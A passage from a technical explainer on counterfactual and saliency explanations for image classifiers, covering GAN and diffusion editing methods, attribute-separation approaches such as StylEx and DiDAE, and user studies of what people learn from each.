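where E_x and E_y are averages over the images in X and Y. D_Y adjusts its weights to increase this quantity, and G adjusts its own to decrease it. F and D_X have a matching loss.

These losses alone would let G turn every healthy X-ray into the same convincing picture of pneumonia, whoever the patient was. The cycle-consistency loss prevents this by translating each image there and back and comparing the result with the original:

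L_cycle = E_x‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E_y‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. To recover the patient's own X-ray, F needs the shape of that patient's ribs and heart, so G has to preserve that information in some form. This encourages G(x) to stay close to x only indirectly, because the formula has no term for the distance between them, whereas the objective of Wachter and colleagues includes a distance term, d.

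An identity loss penalises each generator for changing images that already belong to its target class:

L_identity = E_y‖G(y) − y‖₁ + E_x‖F(x) − x‖₁

So far the classifier has played no part. Mertes and colleagues bring it in with a further loss. Their classifier C returns two probabilities, one for X and one for Y, and the loss measures how far a translated image is from complete certainty about the opposite class:

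L_counter = E_x‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + E_y‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖²

The full objective adds everything together, with λ, μ and γ controlling how much each part counts:

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λL_cycle + μL_identity + γL_counter

The classifier does not change during this training. Once the generators are trained, a new X-ray needs only one pass through G or F.

Because the target is (0, 1), the generators learn to go well beyond the boundary. A healthy X-ray whose translation only just crosses it, with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, still has a loss of 0.49² + 0.49² = 0.48. The generators therefore tend to add or remove more clouding than the classifier would need to change its answer. Mertes and colleagues wanted strong changes that people without medical training could see, and they mention that a target such as (0.49, 0.51) would give images closer to the boundary.

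### What the classifier loss adds

They tested the method on a network that distinguishes healthy lungs from lungs with pneumonia and is right 91.7% of the time. They translated every X-ray in the test set and checked whether the network's prediction changed. They then did the same with an ordinary CycleGAN, which lacks the classifier loss.

| Original label | Class changed, GANterfactual | Class changed, ordinary CycleGAN |
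|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 99.77% | 34.58% |
| Pneumonia | 87.19% | 42.43% |
| All | 94.68% | 37.75% |

An ordinary CycleGAN learns what distinguishes two sets of labelled images. Translating an image from one set to the other would also change the classifier's prediction if the classifier used all of those differences and never made a mistake, but real classifiers make mistakes and may use only some of the features. If pneumonia X-rays were both cloudier and lower in contrast, for example, a CycleGAN would change both features, even for a classifier that relied on contrast alone. The translated image would then show how the two sets differ, but not which difference the classifier used.

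The gap between 94.68% and 37.75% shows how large this difference can be. Nearly two-thirds of the ordinary translations did not change the network's prediction, although it classifies most real X-rays correctly. Presenting those images as explanations would have been wrong. The CycleGAN may have changed features that the network does not use, or changed the right ones too little, but the percentages do not show which.

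Some of the visible changes in a counterfactual image may not have contributed to the changed prediction. GANterfactual keeps the discriminators, which reward any change that makes an image more typical of the other class in the data. In the published examples, the lungs keep their main structure while the clouding appears or disappears, which is consistent with the network responding to clouding. Confirming this would require changing the clouding alone. Mertes and colleagues do not treat whether the prediction changes as a measure of how well the images explain the network, and they ran a separate study with people to measure that.

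### Editing with diffusion models

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To edit a photograph x, the method first adds random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so a later step keeps less of the photograph. Counterfactual methods stop partway, where the overall layout survives but much of the detail has gone. The model then removes the noise step by step, and at each step the method nudges the image in the direction that reduces a loss:

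L = λ_c L_class + λ_p L_perc + λ_1 L_1

L_class falls as the probability of the target class rises. L_perc measures how much the structure and appearance differ from the original, and L_1 measures the difference in pixel values. Like the 2017 objective, these terms favor a new class and a small distance from the original, while the diffusion model keeps the result realistic.

The classifier learned from clean images, so its gradients are unreliable on noisy ones. DiME, an early method of this kind, removes all the noise at every step to give the classifier a clean image, which makes it very slow. FastDiME instead estimates the clean image in a single calculation from the noise that the diffusion model predicts. According to Sevellec and colleagues, ACE starts with an adversarial attack on the classifier and passes the result through the diffusion model, which turns the attack's invisible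 pattern into a visible, meaningful change.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast estimate and adds masks that restrict the edit. At every step, the method calculates the gradient of the classification loss for each pixel and allows changes only where it is largest, in the top 5% of pixels for smiles and the top 10% for the other tasks. A smaller mask inside that area controls what changes in the clean image. In effect, a gradient map determines where the image can change, and the diffusion model generates the new content there. This suits a smile but would not suit sepia, the example that LIME's inventors used, because a colour spread over the whole picture lies mostly outside any such mask.

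*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stays at one noise level, a mixture of 60% photograph and 40% noise. A network predicts a clean image from the mixture in one step. FiRe then uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the mixture, predicts the clean image again, and repeats this up to 15 times. One mask records every area FiRe has edited so far, so that a half-finished change can continue. Another, with soft edges, controls which changes appear in the picture. FiRe stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 0.85.

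### How well the edited images do

The table shows results for adding or removing a smile in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Face similarity compares the original and edited faces using a face-recognition network, and its maximum is 1. "Attributes changed" is the average number of labelled facial attributes each edit altered.

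| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity | Attributes changed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 0.73 | 3.72 | 3.17 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 0.76 | 3.12 | 4.18 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.91 | 2.78 | 0.71 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.93 | 1.71 | 0.69 |

All four methods change the class nearly every time, so the flip rate is little help in choosing between them. Guo and colleagues found that they could reach a 100% flip rate without any mask by pushing harder towards the target class, but the FID was then 15.94 and the faces had visible artefacts. Adding the adaptive masks lowered the FID to 0.71. Part of that improvement comes from leaving most of each photograph untouched, and they acknowledge that FID can be biased when large areas stay the same. A stricter version of FID avoids comparing edited images with their own originals. On that measure MaskDiME scores 3.29, FiRe 3.14 and DiME 4.89,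 so the newer methods still score better than DiME, but by much less.

The newer methods are also faster. MaskDiME takes less than a thirtieth of DiME's time, and FiRe is about three times as fast as MaskDiME, taking 6.37 minutes for 1,000 images.

Stopping early brings FiRe nearer to the original idea of a closest counterfactual. When Zeng and colleagues compared the full method with a version that did not stop at 0.85, on a higher-resolution set of faces, early stopping lowered the FID from 3.47 to 1.98 and the number of attributes changed from 1.42 to 1.22, while 99.9% of the images still changed class. The noise level also matters. At 20%, only 87.3% of the faces changed class, because too little of the picture was open to editing. At 80%, nearly all of them changed class, but the FID rose to 12.6.

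FiRe also did well at removing pacemakers from chest X-rays, where a classifier can use them as a shortcut. Every edited image changed class. The average pixel difference from the original was 0.049, against 0.053 for MaskDiME, and the FID was 17.4, against 22.0. But a pacemaker occupies its own region of the X-ray, so an accurate saliency map could also have revealed this shortcut.

Ordinary photographs are a harder test. On ImageNet photographs of sorrels and zebras, DiME changed the predicted class of none, while MaskDiME changed 99.7% with an FID of 32.5. RCSB, a competing method that restricts edits to a fixed region, had a much better FID of 8.0 but changed only 94.7%. Turning a sorrel into a zebra means replacing a plain brown coat with black and white stripes on the same part of the animal. A successful edit shows that some part of this change matters to the classifier, but not whether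 stripes on a brown horse would have been enough, because the edit changes colour and pattern together.

### Methods from the second half of 2026

Two papers from October 2026 deal with the balance between the classifier and the generative model. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to CLEAR Image, addresses the problem that the two can push an image in opposite directions. At each step, CLEAR splits the classifier's push into a part along the generative model's direction and a part at right angles to it. If the first part points against the model's direction, CLEAR weakens or removes it and leaves the second part unchanged. For example, if the model's direction is (1, 0) and the classifier's push is (−0.6, 0.8), the −0.6 works against the model. At the paper's settings, CLEAR removes it completely and keeps (0, 0.8). On the higher-resolution faces, CLEAR changed the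 class of 99.6% of the smile images with an FID of 2.18, compared with 99.4% and 2.51 for MaskDiME, and took well under half the time.

Like GANterfactual, CounterFlow (by Sevellec and colleagues) trains a translator once, then uses it on any image. The translator learns a path from an image of one class to a similar image of another. Its training also includes a classifier loss, as GANterfactual's does. As another safeguard against explaining the data instead of the classifier, CounterFlow sorts its training images by the classifier's predictions, not by their labels.

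These methods all search for any realistic edit that changes the prediction, so a person can't choose which feature to change and has to judge afterwards what the edit altered. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) comes closer to the edits in the table of five classifiers. Its system, C-VCE, lets a user turn named concepts on or off while the diffusion model produces the image. The classifier is part of the generative model, so C-VCE explains its own predictions and not those of an existing network. It also preserves correlations between features, which makes the images more plausible but means that turning off red could change the stripes as well.

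## When a counterfactual changes several features at once

Suppose a generative model turns the bird's red striped wing into a plain brown one, and the predicted species changes. The viewer learns that the classifier uses the wing's colour, texture or both, which is little more than a heatmap would show. Such an edit is no better than LIME's black fill for distinguishing classifiers A to E.

A minimal edit also leaves doubt about which case applies. When features could fade gradually, one closest counterfactual could fit both A and C, and another could fit both D and E. The same pairs remain indistinguishable if an edit can only remove a feature completely and the class changes only when the output drops below 0.5. Removing colour is then enough to change the class for both A and C, while D and E each require removing both features.

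### Where the extra changes come from

A generative model learns which features go together in its training images, and its edits tend to keep them together. Oueslati and colleagues tested how strong this tendency is in C-VCE, their system for turning named concepts on or off. When they tried to add beards to faces that CelebA labels female, a separate classifier found a beard in only 1.3% of the results. An older diffusion method reached 74.8%, but its images had visible artefacts. When they changed female faces to male, C-VCE removed makeup but kept long hair, because CelebA includes men with long hair.

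Oueslati and colleagues count the missing beards as a strength because the images stay realistic, but the omission makes C-VCE less useful for testing a classifier. Finding out whether a classifier responds to beards or to other features of men's faces requires images that change one without the other, which C-VCE rarely produces. The researchers' main measures cover pixel distance, realism, identity and whether the target attribute appears, but not how many other concepts changed with it.

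One common measure, the counterfactual difference, gives better scores to edits that change correlated features together. Guo and colleagues describe it as a check that an edit's changes stay consistent with correlations in the training data, and lower scores are better. For smiles in CelebA, RCSB changed the fewest attributes of the methods they compared, 2.24 on average, but had the worst counterfactual difference, 2.78. Some shared change is natural, since a smile raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, and CelebA labels these separately. But an explanation that has to separate two correlated features must change one without the other, which worsens its score on this measure.

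Edits can also include changes that the classifier doesn't need. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) tested this with two smile classifiers, one trained on pictures in which the men smiled and the women did not, and the other on pictures without that pattern. They made counterfactuals for both and used a separate network to measure how often the person's apparent gender changed. The table compares these rates with the rate expected from each classifier's measured bias. DiVE is their method, and the other two are older.

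| Classifier and edit | Expected | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, smile added | 75% | 12% | 29% | 22% |
| Biased, smile removed | 67% | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| Unbiased, smile added | 4% | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| Unbiased, smile removed | 0% | 8% | 15% | 7% |

All three methods changed gender too often for the unbiased classifier and far too rarely for the biased one. A viewer who saw one of the extra changes could wrongly conclude that the unbiased classifier was biased. With only a single counterfactual for the biased classifier, a viewer would have missed the bias more than half the time.

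### Asking for several different counterfactuals

Sometimes several edits are equally small, as removing colour and removing texture are for classifier C. A search for one counterfactual then returns either of them, more or less by accident. DiVE looks for several at once. It compresses a face into a list of numbers, z, and searches for n changes to that list, ε₁ to ε_n, that minimise

Σ L_CF(ε_i) + λ Σ L_prox(ε_i) + α L_div

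L_CF is small when the classifier gives the target answer. L_prox keeps the new image close to the original and the change to z sparse. L_div keeps the explanations apart:

L_div = √( Σ_{i≠j} cos²(ε_i, ε_j) )

If two changes alter only the number for colour, their cosine is 1 or −1, and L_div is large. If one alters colour and the other texture, their cosine is 0. For C, the search should therefore return a brown striped wing and a plain red one, and that pair would rule out the other four classifiers. The search wouldn't help with D or E, because the only counterfactual for each removes both features.

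This works only if z has separate numbers for colour and texture. DiVE's autoencoder learns to make its numbers vary independently, but Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no method can recover the true factors behind a set of images. For a classifier that predicts "young", the best version of DiVE still changed an average of 4.58 facial attributes per explanation.

That version is also designed to avoid trivial explanations, such as making a face look younger to explain a "young" classifier. It estimates how strongly each number in z affects the classifier, groups the numbers that act together, and changes only one group per explanation. An explanation exposes a feature the classifier should not be using when it changes the classifier's prediction but an independent network still predicts the original class. This happened in 51% of that version's explanations, compared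 with 44% for ordinary DiVE and 5% for Progressive Exaggeration.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) presents SCE, a method that generates counterfactuals one after another and prevents each from reusing earlier changes. SCE found that a "blond" classifier's answer could be changed either by darkening the hair or by altering features that distinguish men from women, for instance by adding a beard. The second change reveals that the classifier uses gender-related features as a shortcut, which darkening the hair alone would not show.

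They also question whether the smallest change is the best one to show. If a face is close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", several faint, unrelated changes may be enough to push it across. They would rather change the mouth clearly and leave everything else alone. For classifier C, this means showing a wing with no red instead of one whose red and stripes have both faded a little.

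The diversity score compares two counterfactuals of each face. The lists Δ₁ and Δ₂ record how 40 attribute scores change in each counterfactual, and the diversity is 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂). It is 0 when both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions. For the blond classifier, SCE scored 75.5% and the best of three other methods scored 51.9%.

But SCE applies its locks partly to areas of the picture. That works for a hat and a bow tie, which are in different places. If the first counterfactual recolours the wing and SCE then locks those pixels, however, the second can't remove the wing's stripes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, confirms that SCE's way of separating features does not work when they overlap.

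### How StylEx separates attributes

StylEx, the system from *Explaining in Style*, searches for attributes that matter to a classifier, then shows the effect of each one separately. It builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator has many numerical controls called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes a single visual property, such as whether an animal's mouth is open.

An ordinary StyleGAN2 never sees the classifier, so it may not learn a control for a subtle detail that the classifier uses. StylEx therefore trains the generator G with the classifier C in the loop. An encoder E compresses a photograph x into a code, and G rebuilds the photograph from that code and the classifier's output:

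x′ = G(E(x), C(x))

The training loss has four parts:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls, with L_cls = D_KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

L_adv is the usual GAN loss, and L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps training stable. L_rec measures how much the rebuilt photograph differs from the original. L_cls measures how much the classifier's probabilities differ between the two, so it rises if the generator leaves out a detail that the classifier uses.

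The next step, AttFind, searches the style coordinates. For a target class such as "dog", it moves each coordinate up and down in photographs that the classifier assigns to another class, and records the change in the "dog" score. The coordinate and direction with the largest average effect become the first attribute. AttFind then sets aside the photographs in which that change had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest. It discards a coordinate if moving it up and moving it down both raise the score on average.

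To explain the classification of one photograph, StylEx can rank attributes by how much changing each one affects the classifier's output, and show a separate edited image for each with the new probability. It can also combine the changes, each time adding the attribute with the largest further effect, until the class changes. For one diseased leaf, three attributes each had a small effect, but changing all three made the classifier label the leaf healthy. Showing both the separate and joint effects gives much more information than the final image alone.

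The paper tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and had to pick which of two other animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The baseline was an earlier method of choosing coordinates from an ordinary StyleGAN2.

| Classifier | Correct with StylEx | Correct with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
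| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% |

A second group described the most prominent change in each animation in one to four words. For all but one of StylEx's attributes, all the descriptions had a word in common. For example, everyone wrote "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. With the earlier method, the descriptions had a word in common for fewer than half of the attributes.

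So people can recognise and name the attributes. But asking people for the most prominent change would not reveal a smaller one. If a coordinate added glasses and also smoothed the skin a little, everyone might write "glasses", even if the classifier was responding to the skin.

*Explaining in Style* also measured how often changing up to ten attributes changed the class that the classifier assigned to a photograph. The rate was 93.9% for perceived age, 91.2% for leaves, 66.7% for species of wild cats and 25.0% for cats and dogs. When the image generator was trained without the classifier, the rate for leaves fell to 58.2%. For photographs of the retina, it fell from 100% to zero, because the classifier labeled every generated retina healthy.

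AttFind can miss features whose effect appears only when they are changed together, as in classifier D. Removing either colour or texture alone leaves D's output at 0.9, so neither appears to have an effect. The search for combinations has the same problem, because it adds one attribute at a time and neither of these changes the output on its own. The problem may be less severe in practice, because some photographs may show only one of the two features, and a real network's score would probably move a little after a single change. Testing pairs of attributes would reveal the dependence directly, but ten attributes already have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations.

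### Editing along one direction at a time

DiDAE, the October 2026 method of Bender, Kunz and colleagues, starts from a network that already represents images in a general way, such as CLIP. This network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, z. A dictionary supplies directions v₁, v₂ and so on within that list, and each should correspond to one concept. To edit concept k, DiDAE changes its amount from c_k to c′_k:

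z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k)v_k

A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image. It also receives a second code, taken from the original photograph, which preserves what z leaves out.

The directions can come from labelled attributes, from finding where z varies most, or from a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of patterns, only a few of them active in any image. The last two methods, which don't use labels, don't guarantee that each direction matches a single feature. On simple drawings of a square, the directions of greatest variation separated the square's shade from the background's but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions.

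To determine which way to move each concept, DiDAE also fits a linear copy of the classifier to z. It then moves the concept towards the other class, as far as the most extreme value in a set of real images. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) presented a preliminary version in January that moved along a direction until the linear copy's score had exactly reversed. That can exaggerate weak features. If the score is 1 and each step along a direction changes it by 0.5, reversing it to −1 takes 4 steps. If each step changes it by only 0.01, reversing it takes 200, and the resulting image may look nothing like a real one.

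The researchers used six datasets: two synthetic ones, CelebA faces, tissue images, pictures of reptiles, and ImageNet photographs of vehicles and boats. On CelebA, they deliberately trained a "blond" classifier on images in which hair colour predicted gender 98% of the time. A separate network then measured how much each edit changed the hair, Δ₁, and the gender, Δ₂. They calculated how well an edit kept to one of them as

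sparsity = (√2 − (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|) / √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)) / (√2 − 1)

An edit gets a score of 1 if it changes only one of the two features and 0 if it changes both equally. If one change is four times as large as the other, the score is 0.49. Diversity was calculated from two edits of the same face, as SCE's developers had done, but with these two features instead of 40. The flip rate in the table counts a face only if the edit also changed the answer of a separately trained copy of the classifier. DAE is a diffusion autoencoder that makes one combined edit.

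| Method | Flip rate | Diversity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 53.6% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| FastDiME | 8.4% | 29.1% | 35.3% |
| SCE | 96.5% | 22.8% | 29.5% |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 71.8% | 61.1% |

DiDAE separated hair from gender best but changed the predicted class much less often than SCE. Bender and colleagues explain that the classifier relies on both features about equally, so when only the hair changes, the gender still supports the original class and the prediction is close to chance. Classifier E likewise outputs exactly 0.5 when either feature changes alone. Ranking methods by how often they change the predicted class would therefore favour edits that change both features at once.

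For faces, the comparison somewhat favours DiDAE, because the measuring network learned from the same labels as DiDAE's directions. On the tissue images, where the directions came from unlabelled data, DiDAE's diversity was 7.9%, which is higher than FastDiME's 5.1% but so low that it hardly counts as separating the features.

A more practical test is whether the edits can help repair a classifier. The researchers added images in which only the misleading feature had changed, kept the original labels, and trained the blond classifier further. Training with DiDAE's images removed 35.5% of the classifier's average error across groups, compared with 23.4% for SCE's.

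DiDAE can also search a ready-made dictionary for directions that a classifier uses. On a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, it tried a dictionary of 6,144 directions. It counted an edit only if the finished image changed the classifier's answer and the intended concept had moved the right way. A direction automatically named "tracks" ranked second, with 40 such edits. The images showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track, often with no car left in the picture, so the name alone would have misled a viewer. The edits changed much more than the rails, but they still counted because the check does not test whether everything else stayed the same.

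In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) compare two groups of medical images, separate what the groups share from what is specific to each, and swap only the specific part. They leave out the classifier to avoid its biases. The resulting images can show how patients differ from healthy people, but not the biases that someone checking a classifier needs to see.

### What single-attribute edits can establish

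The two removals distinguish A to E only if each edit changes just one feature. D and a classifier that uses neither feature both still output 0.9 after each single removal, but a third photograph with both features removed tells them apart. The outputs show how this classifier responds to these changes in this photograph. Repeating the edits on many photographs would show whether the pattern is general.

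The generator determines which features anyone can test. If it has no control for stripes, no edit will show whether stripes matter, and the classifier may use them even though they are not on the list of attributes. In StylEx's results for cats and dogs, the top ten attributes changed the class of only a quarter of the photographs, and it took 40 to reach 94%. Someone who saw only the top ten would have an incomplete picture of what separates the classes.

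The way the generator stores a feature can also prevent it from being edited. In DiDAE, the second code may carry pose, layout and texture that the edited list z leaves out. If the stripes are stored there, they stay the same whichever direction DiDAE edits, and a classifier that relies on stripes may appear to ignore the wing. If the wings in the data vary only from red to orange, a colour edit will also stop at orange and may not affect a classifier that would react strongly to brown.

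People can check for unwanted changes by running other classifiers on the edited image, as Cohen and colleagues did with faces. If a "striped" classifier's output stays the same after the wing turns brown, the edit is more likely to have left the stripes alone. This check needs a classifier for every feature that might have changed, and those classifiers may also confuse red with stripes if they were trained on images of birds that have both.

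### Images that change only what the classifier ignores

A counterfactual shows that a change matters, but it leaves open whether the classifier also uses other features. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, give the example of a system that refuses a loan. "With a higher income, you would get the loan" doesn't rule out that skin colour also played a part. They generate alterfactual images, which change as much as possible while the classifier's output stays the same. For an input x, a classifier M and its decision boundary B, they look for the image a that solves

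maximise d(x, a) subject to M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

The first condition keeps the class the same, and the second keeps the image equally far from the decision boundary. A large change is more informative than a small one because it shows that even an extreme version of a feature makes no difference.

They train a GAN with four loss terms. The usual adversarial term makes the images realistic and typical of their class. A classification term keeps the classifier's output close to its original value, a similarity term rewards images that look different from the original, and a boundary term penalises movement towards or away from the classifier's decision boundary. Because a deep network's boundary is hard to calculate, they approximate it with a support vector machine, a simpler classifier with a flat boundary, trained on signals from the network's second-to-last layer. To make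 counterfactuals instead, they target the opposite class, reward similarity to the original and drop the boundary term.

They tested this on small greyscale pictures of ankle boots and sneakers, using a classifier that was right 96.7% of the time. The alterfactual images kept their class 96.2% of the time and had an average similarity to the originals of 0.32, where 1 means identical. The counterfactual images changed class 87.7% of the time and had an average similarity of 0.90. In the published examples, the alterfactual images changed the shade of the shoe or the width of the boot's shaft, while the counterfactuals added or removed the shaft. Together, these examples suggest that the classifier's output depends on whether the shoe has a shaft, and not on the shaft's width or the shoe's shade.

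If an edit changes an image's colour and texture together and the class changes, either feature could be responsible. Such an edit is easier to interpret when the output stays the same, because the simplest conclusion is then that neither feature matters. For each of the classifiers A to E, the output would change.

A feature can matter to a classifier even when changing it leaves the output the same. Classifier D's output stays at 0.9 when the striped wing is made brown, although the original colour alone would be enough to keep the output high if the stripes disappeared. The image therefore wrongly suggests that colour is irrelevant. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance from the boundary does not guarantee that only irrelevant features changed, but they found it a good indicator in their experiments.

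Two changes can also cancel out. Suppose a bird's wing is somewhat faded, with c = 0.6 and t = 0.7, so that classifier E outputs 0.1 + 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.62. An edit that lowers c to 0.3 and raises t to 1 leaves the output at 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.62, even though E uses both features. Changing only the colour would show that E uses it, because the output would fall to 0.50.

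## What people learn from maps and from counterfactuals

An explanation can contain the right information and still teach people nothing, or lead them to identify the wrong feature. Researchers therefore have to show people saliency maps and counterfactual images and then test what they learned.

### Which features people name after seeing a map

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images with the network's answers, half of which were wrong. Half of the participants also saw an LRP map for each of these 12 images. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to judge.

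Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, and those without maps 55.1%. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than someone who answered "yes" every time, who would have been right 71% of the time, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants did not know this, and they predicted that the network would be correct in 67.3% of cases, when it was correct in only 42.9%.

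For each photograph, participants also listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted these into things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, outline and fur, and general attributes, such as colour, background and image quality. Features of the first kind made up 83.9% of the answers from participants who saw maps and 54.6% from those who did not. For horses, people who saw maps named the legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and the colour and background less often.

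Maps clearly influenced which features people named, but it's less clear that they made people overlook colour. The percentages are shares of each person's answers, so naming the legs more often lowers colour's share even if the person names colour just as often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps might lead people to neglect attributes that a map can't highlight, but say they cannot tell from their data.

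The study also did not test which features the network used. The maps steered people towards the right answer if the network relied on the horses' outlines, but away from it if the network relied on coat colour.

### Counterfactual X-rays against LIME and LRP

Mertes and colleagues compared maps with counterfactual images, using the pneumonia classifier for which they had built GANterfactual. They analysed the answers of 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in healthcare. Each participant saw either LIME maps, LRP maps or counterfactual images.

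All participants worked through the same 12 X-rays. A slider turned each X-ray into its counterfactual image or faded in a map. The LIME maps marked the five most important regions. Participants first gave their own diagnosis, then predicted whether the classifier would classify the X-ray as "pneumonia" or "healthy", then saw its actual output. The classifier was wrong about six of the 12 X-rays, so participants could not predict its outputs well just by making the right diagnosis.

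After the last X-ray, participants described what they thought the classifier relied on when it predicted pneumonia and when it predicted healthy lungs. Each of the two answers earned one point if it mentioned clouding (or clear lungs, in the healthy case) and half a point if it mentioned contrast or clear edges, for a maximum total of two points.

The table gives the counterfactual group's advantage as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

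| Measure | Against LRP | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing its reasoning correctly | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Confidence in their predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Confidence that they could detect pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | Not significant |
| Feeling relaxed | 0.96 | Not significant |
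| Feeling less angry | 0.83 | Not significant |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.55 means the average person in the counterfactual group predicted better than about 94% of the LIME group. An effect size of 0.66 means the average person in the counterfactual group described the classifier's reasoning better than about 75% of the LIME group.

According to the paper's abstract, counterfactuals led to significantly better results than LIME and LRP on several measures, including trust and emotions. For trust and emotions, the results support this claim only against LRP. The paper's test statistic for trust against LIME (−0.29) is also inconsistent with its p-value (0.07), so at least one is wrong, though neither would be significant.

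The trust result may be more worrying for LIME. The LIME group trusted the system about as much as the counterfactual group did, but understood it less well. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified.

Every group in the study received an explanation, so the results show that counterfactual images worked better than these maps, but not whether the maps helped, made no difference or confused people.

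### When the picture gives away the answer

The largest effect was on predicting the classifier's answers, but it is also the hardest to interpret. When participants in the counterfactual group moved the slider fully to the right, they saw the X-ray altered towards the opposite class. If the lungs became clearer, the classifier had almost certainly answered "pneumonia", and if they became cloudier, "healthy". Participants learned the classifier's answer after every X-ray, so they could have picked up this rule early and used it for the rest.

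The maps gave no comparable clue to the classifier's answer. As Mertes and colleagues point out, clear and cloudy lungs appear in the same places, so a map highlights similar areas for either answer. Part of the difference between the groups therefore reflects how much each kind of picture revealed the answer. Printing the answer under each X-ray would have let participants predict it perfectly without teaching them what the classifier responds to.

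The description score is a better test of whether people found the feature, because participants had to put it into words. Those who had seen maps often named places instead of features. One thought the classifier was using the areas around the lungs, including the spine, heart, abdomen and armpits. We would expect this mistake if people know where the important area is but have to guess what matters there.

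But the description score does not test whether people can tell apart features that share the same pixels. "Opacity", "white colour" and "lung shadows" all earned a full point, so the same answer would have earned full marks whether the classifier responded to the average brightness of the lungs or to their hazy texture. The scoring also assumes that the classifier relied on clouding, which is likely but unconfirmed.

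Mertes and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks like this one, in which texture distinguishes the classes. They make no general claim about tasks that depend on which objects are present or where the objects are. They also warn that experts might find their deliberately strong edits exaggerated.

Explanations based on regions can also do very well when the questions suit them. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) developed a diagram that shows several small parts of a photograph, each enough for the network to recognise the object, and how far the network's confidence falls as further patches are removed. They gave 60 engineering students ten pairs of partly covered photographs and asked which of each pair the network would classify with more confidence. Guessing would give 5 right answers on average; students with the diagram averaged 8.6, while students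 with one of two ordinary saliency maps averaged 5.4 and 5.3.

The students with ordinary maps therefore learned almost nothing that helped them answer these questions, even though the questions were about regions. One likely reason is that a single map, like LIME's scores, does not show how regions combine. The diagram does show this, but it can't separate the features within a region.

### Colour and shape on the same animal

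Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, came much closer to testing whether people can separate features found in the same place. They created Two4Two, a set of computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The animals' colour ranges from red to blue, and their blocks range from cubes to spheres. Colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, but the researchers can change either one alone.

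A network was trained on pictures in which the animal's colour helped identify it when its legs were hard to judge. The shape of the animal's blocks was also correlated with the class, but only when the legs already made the answer clear. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

The study had three groups, none of which saw saliency maps. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how certain the network was that each showed Peeky or Stretchy. Another saw counterfactual images. The third saw concepts, presented as rows of pictures with highlighted regions. The researchers had extracted these concepts by matrix factorisation, much as CRAFT does.

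The counterfactuals came from the classifier itself, which was an invertible network, one that can run backwards. It turns a picture x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) and computes its output as wᵀz + b. To make a counterfactual, the researchers moved z in the direction of the weights w and ran the network backwards:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This changes the output by αwᵀw, so they could choose α to produce exactly the change they wanted. Each row of the display showed one animal at several values of α, gradually turning from one class into the other.

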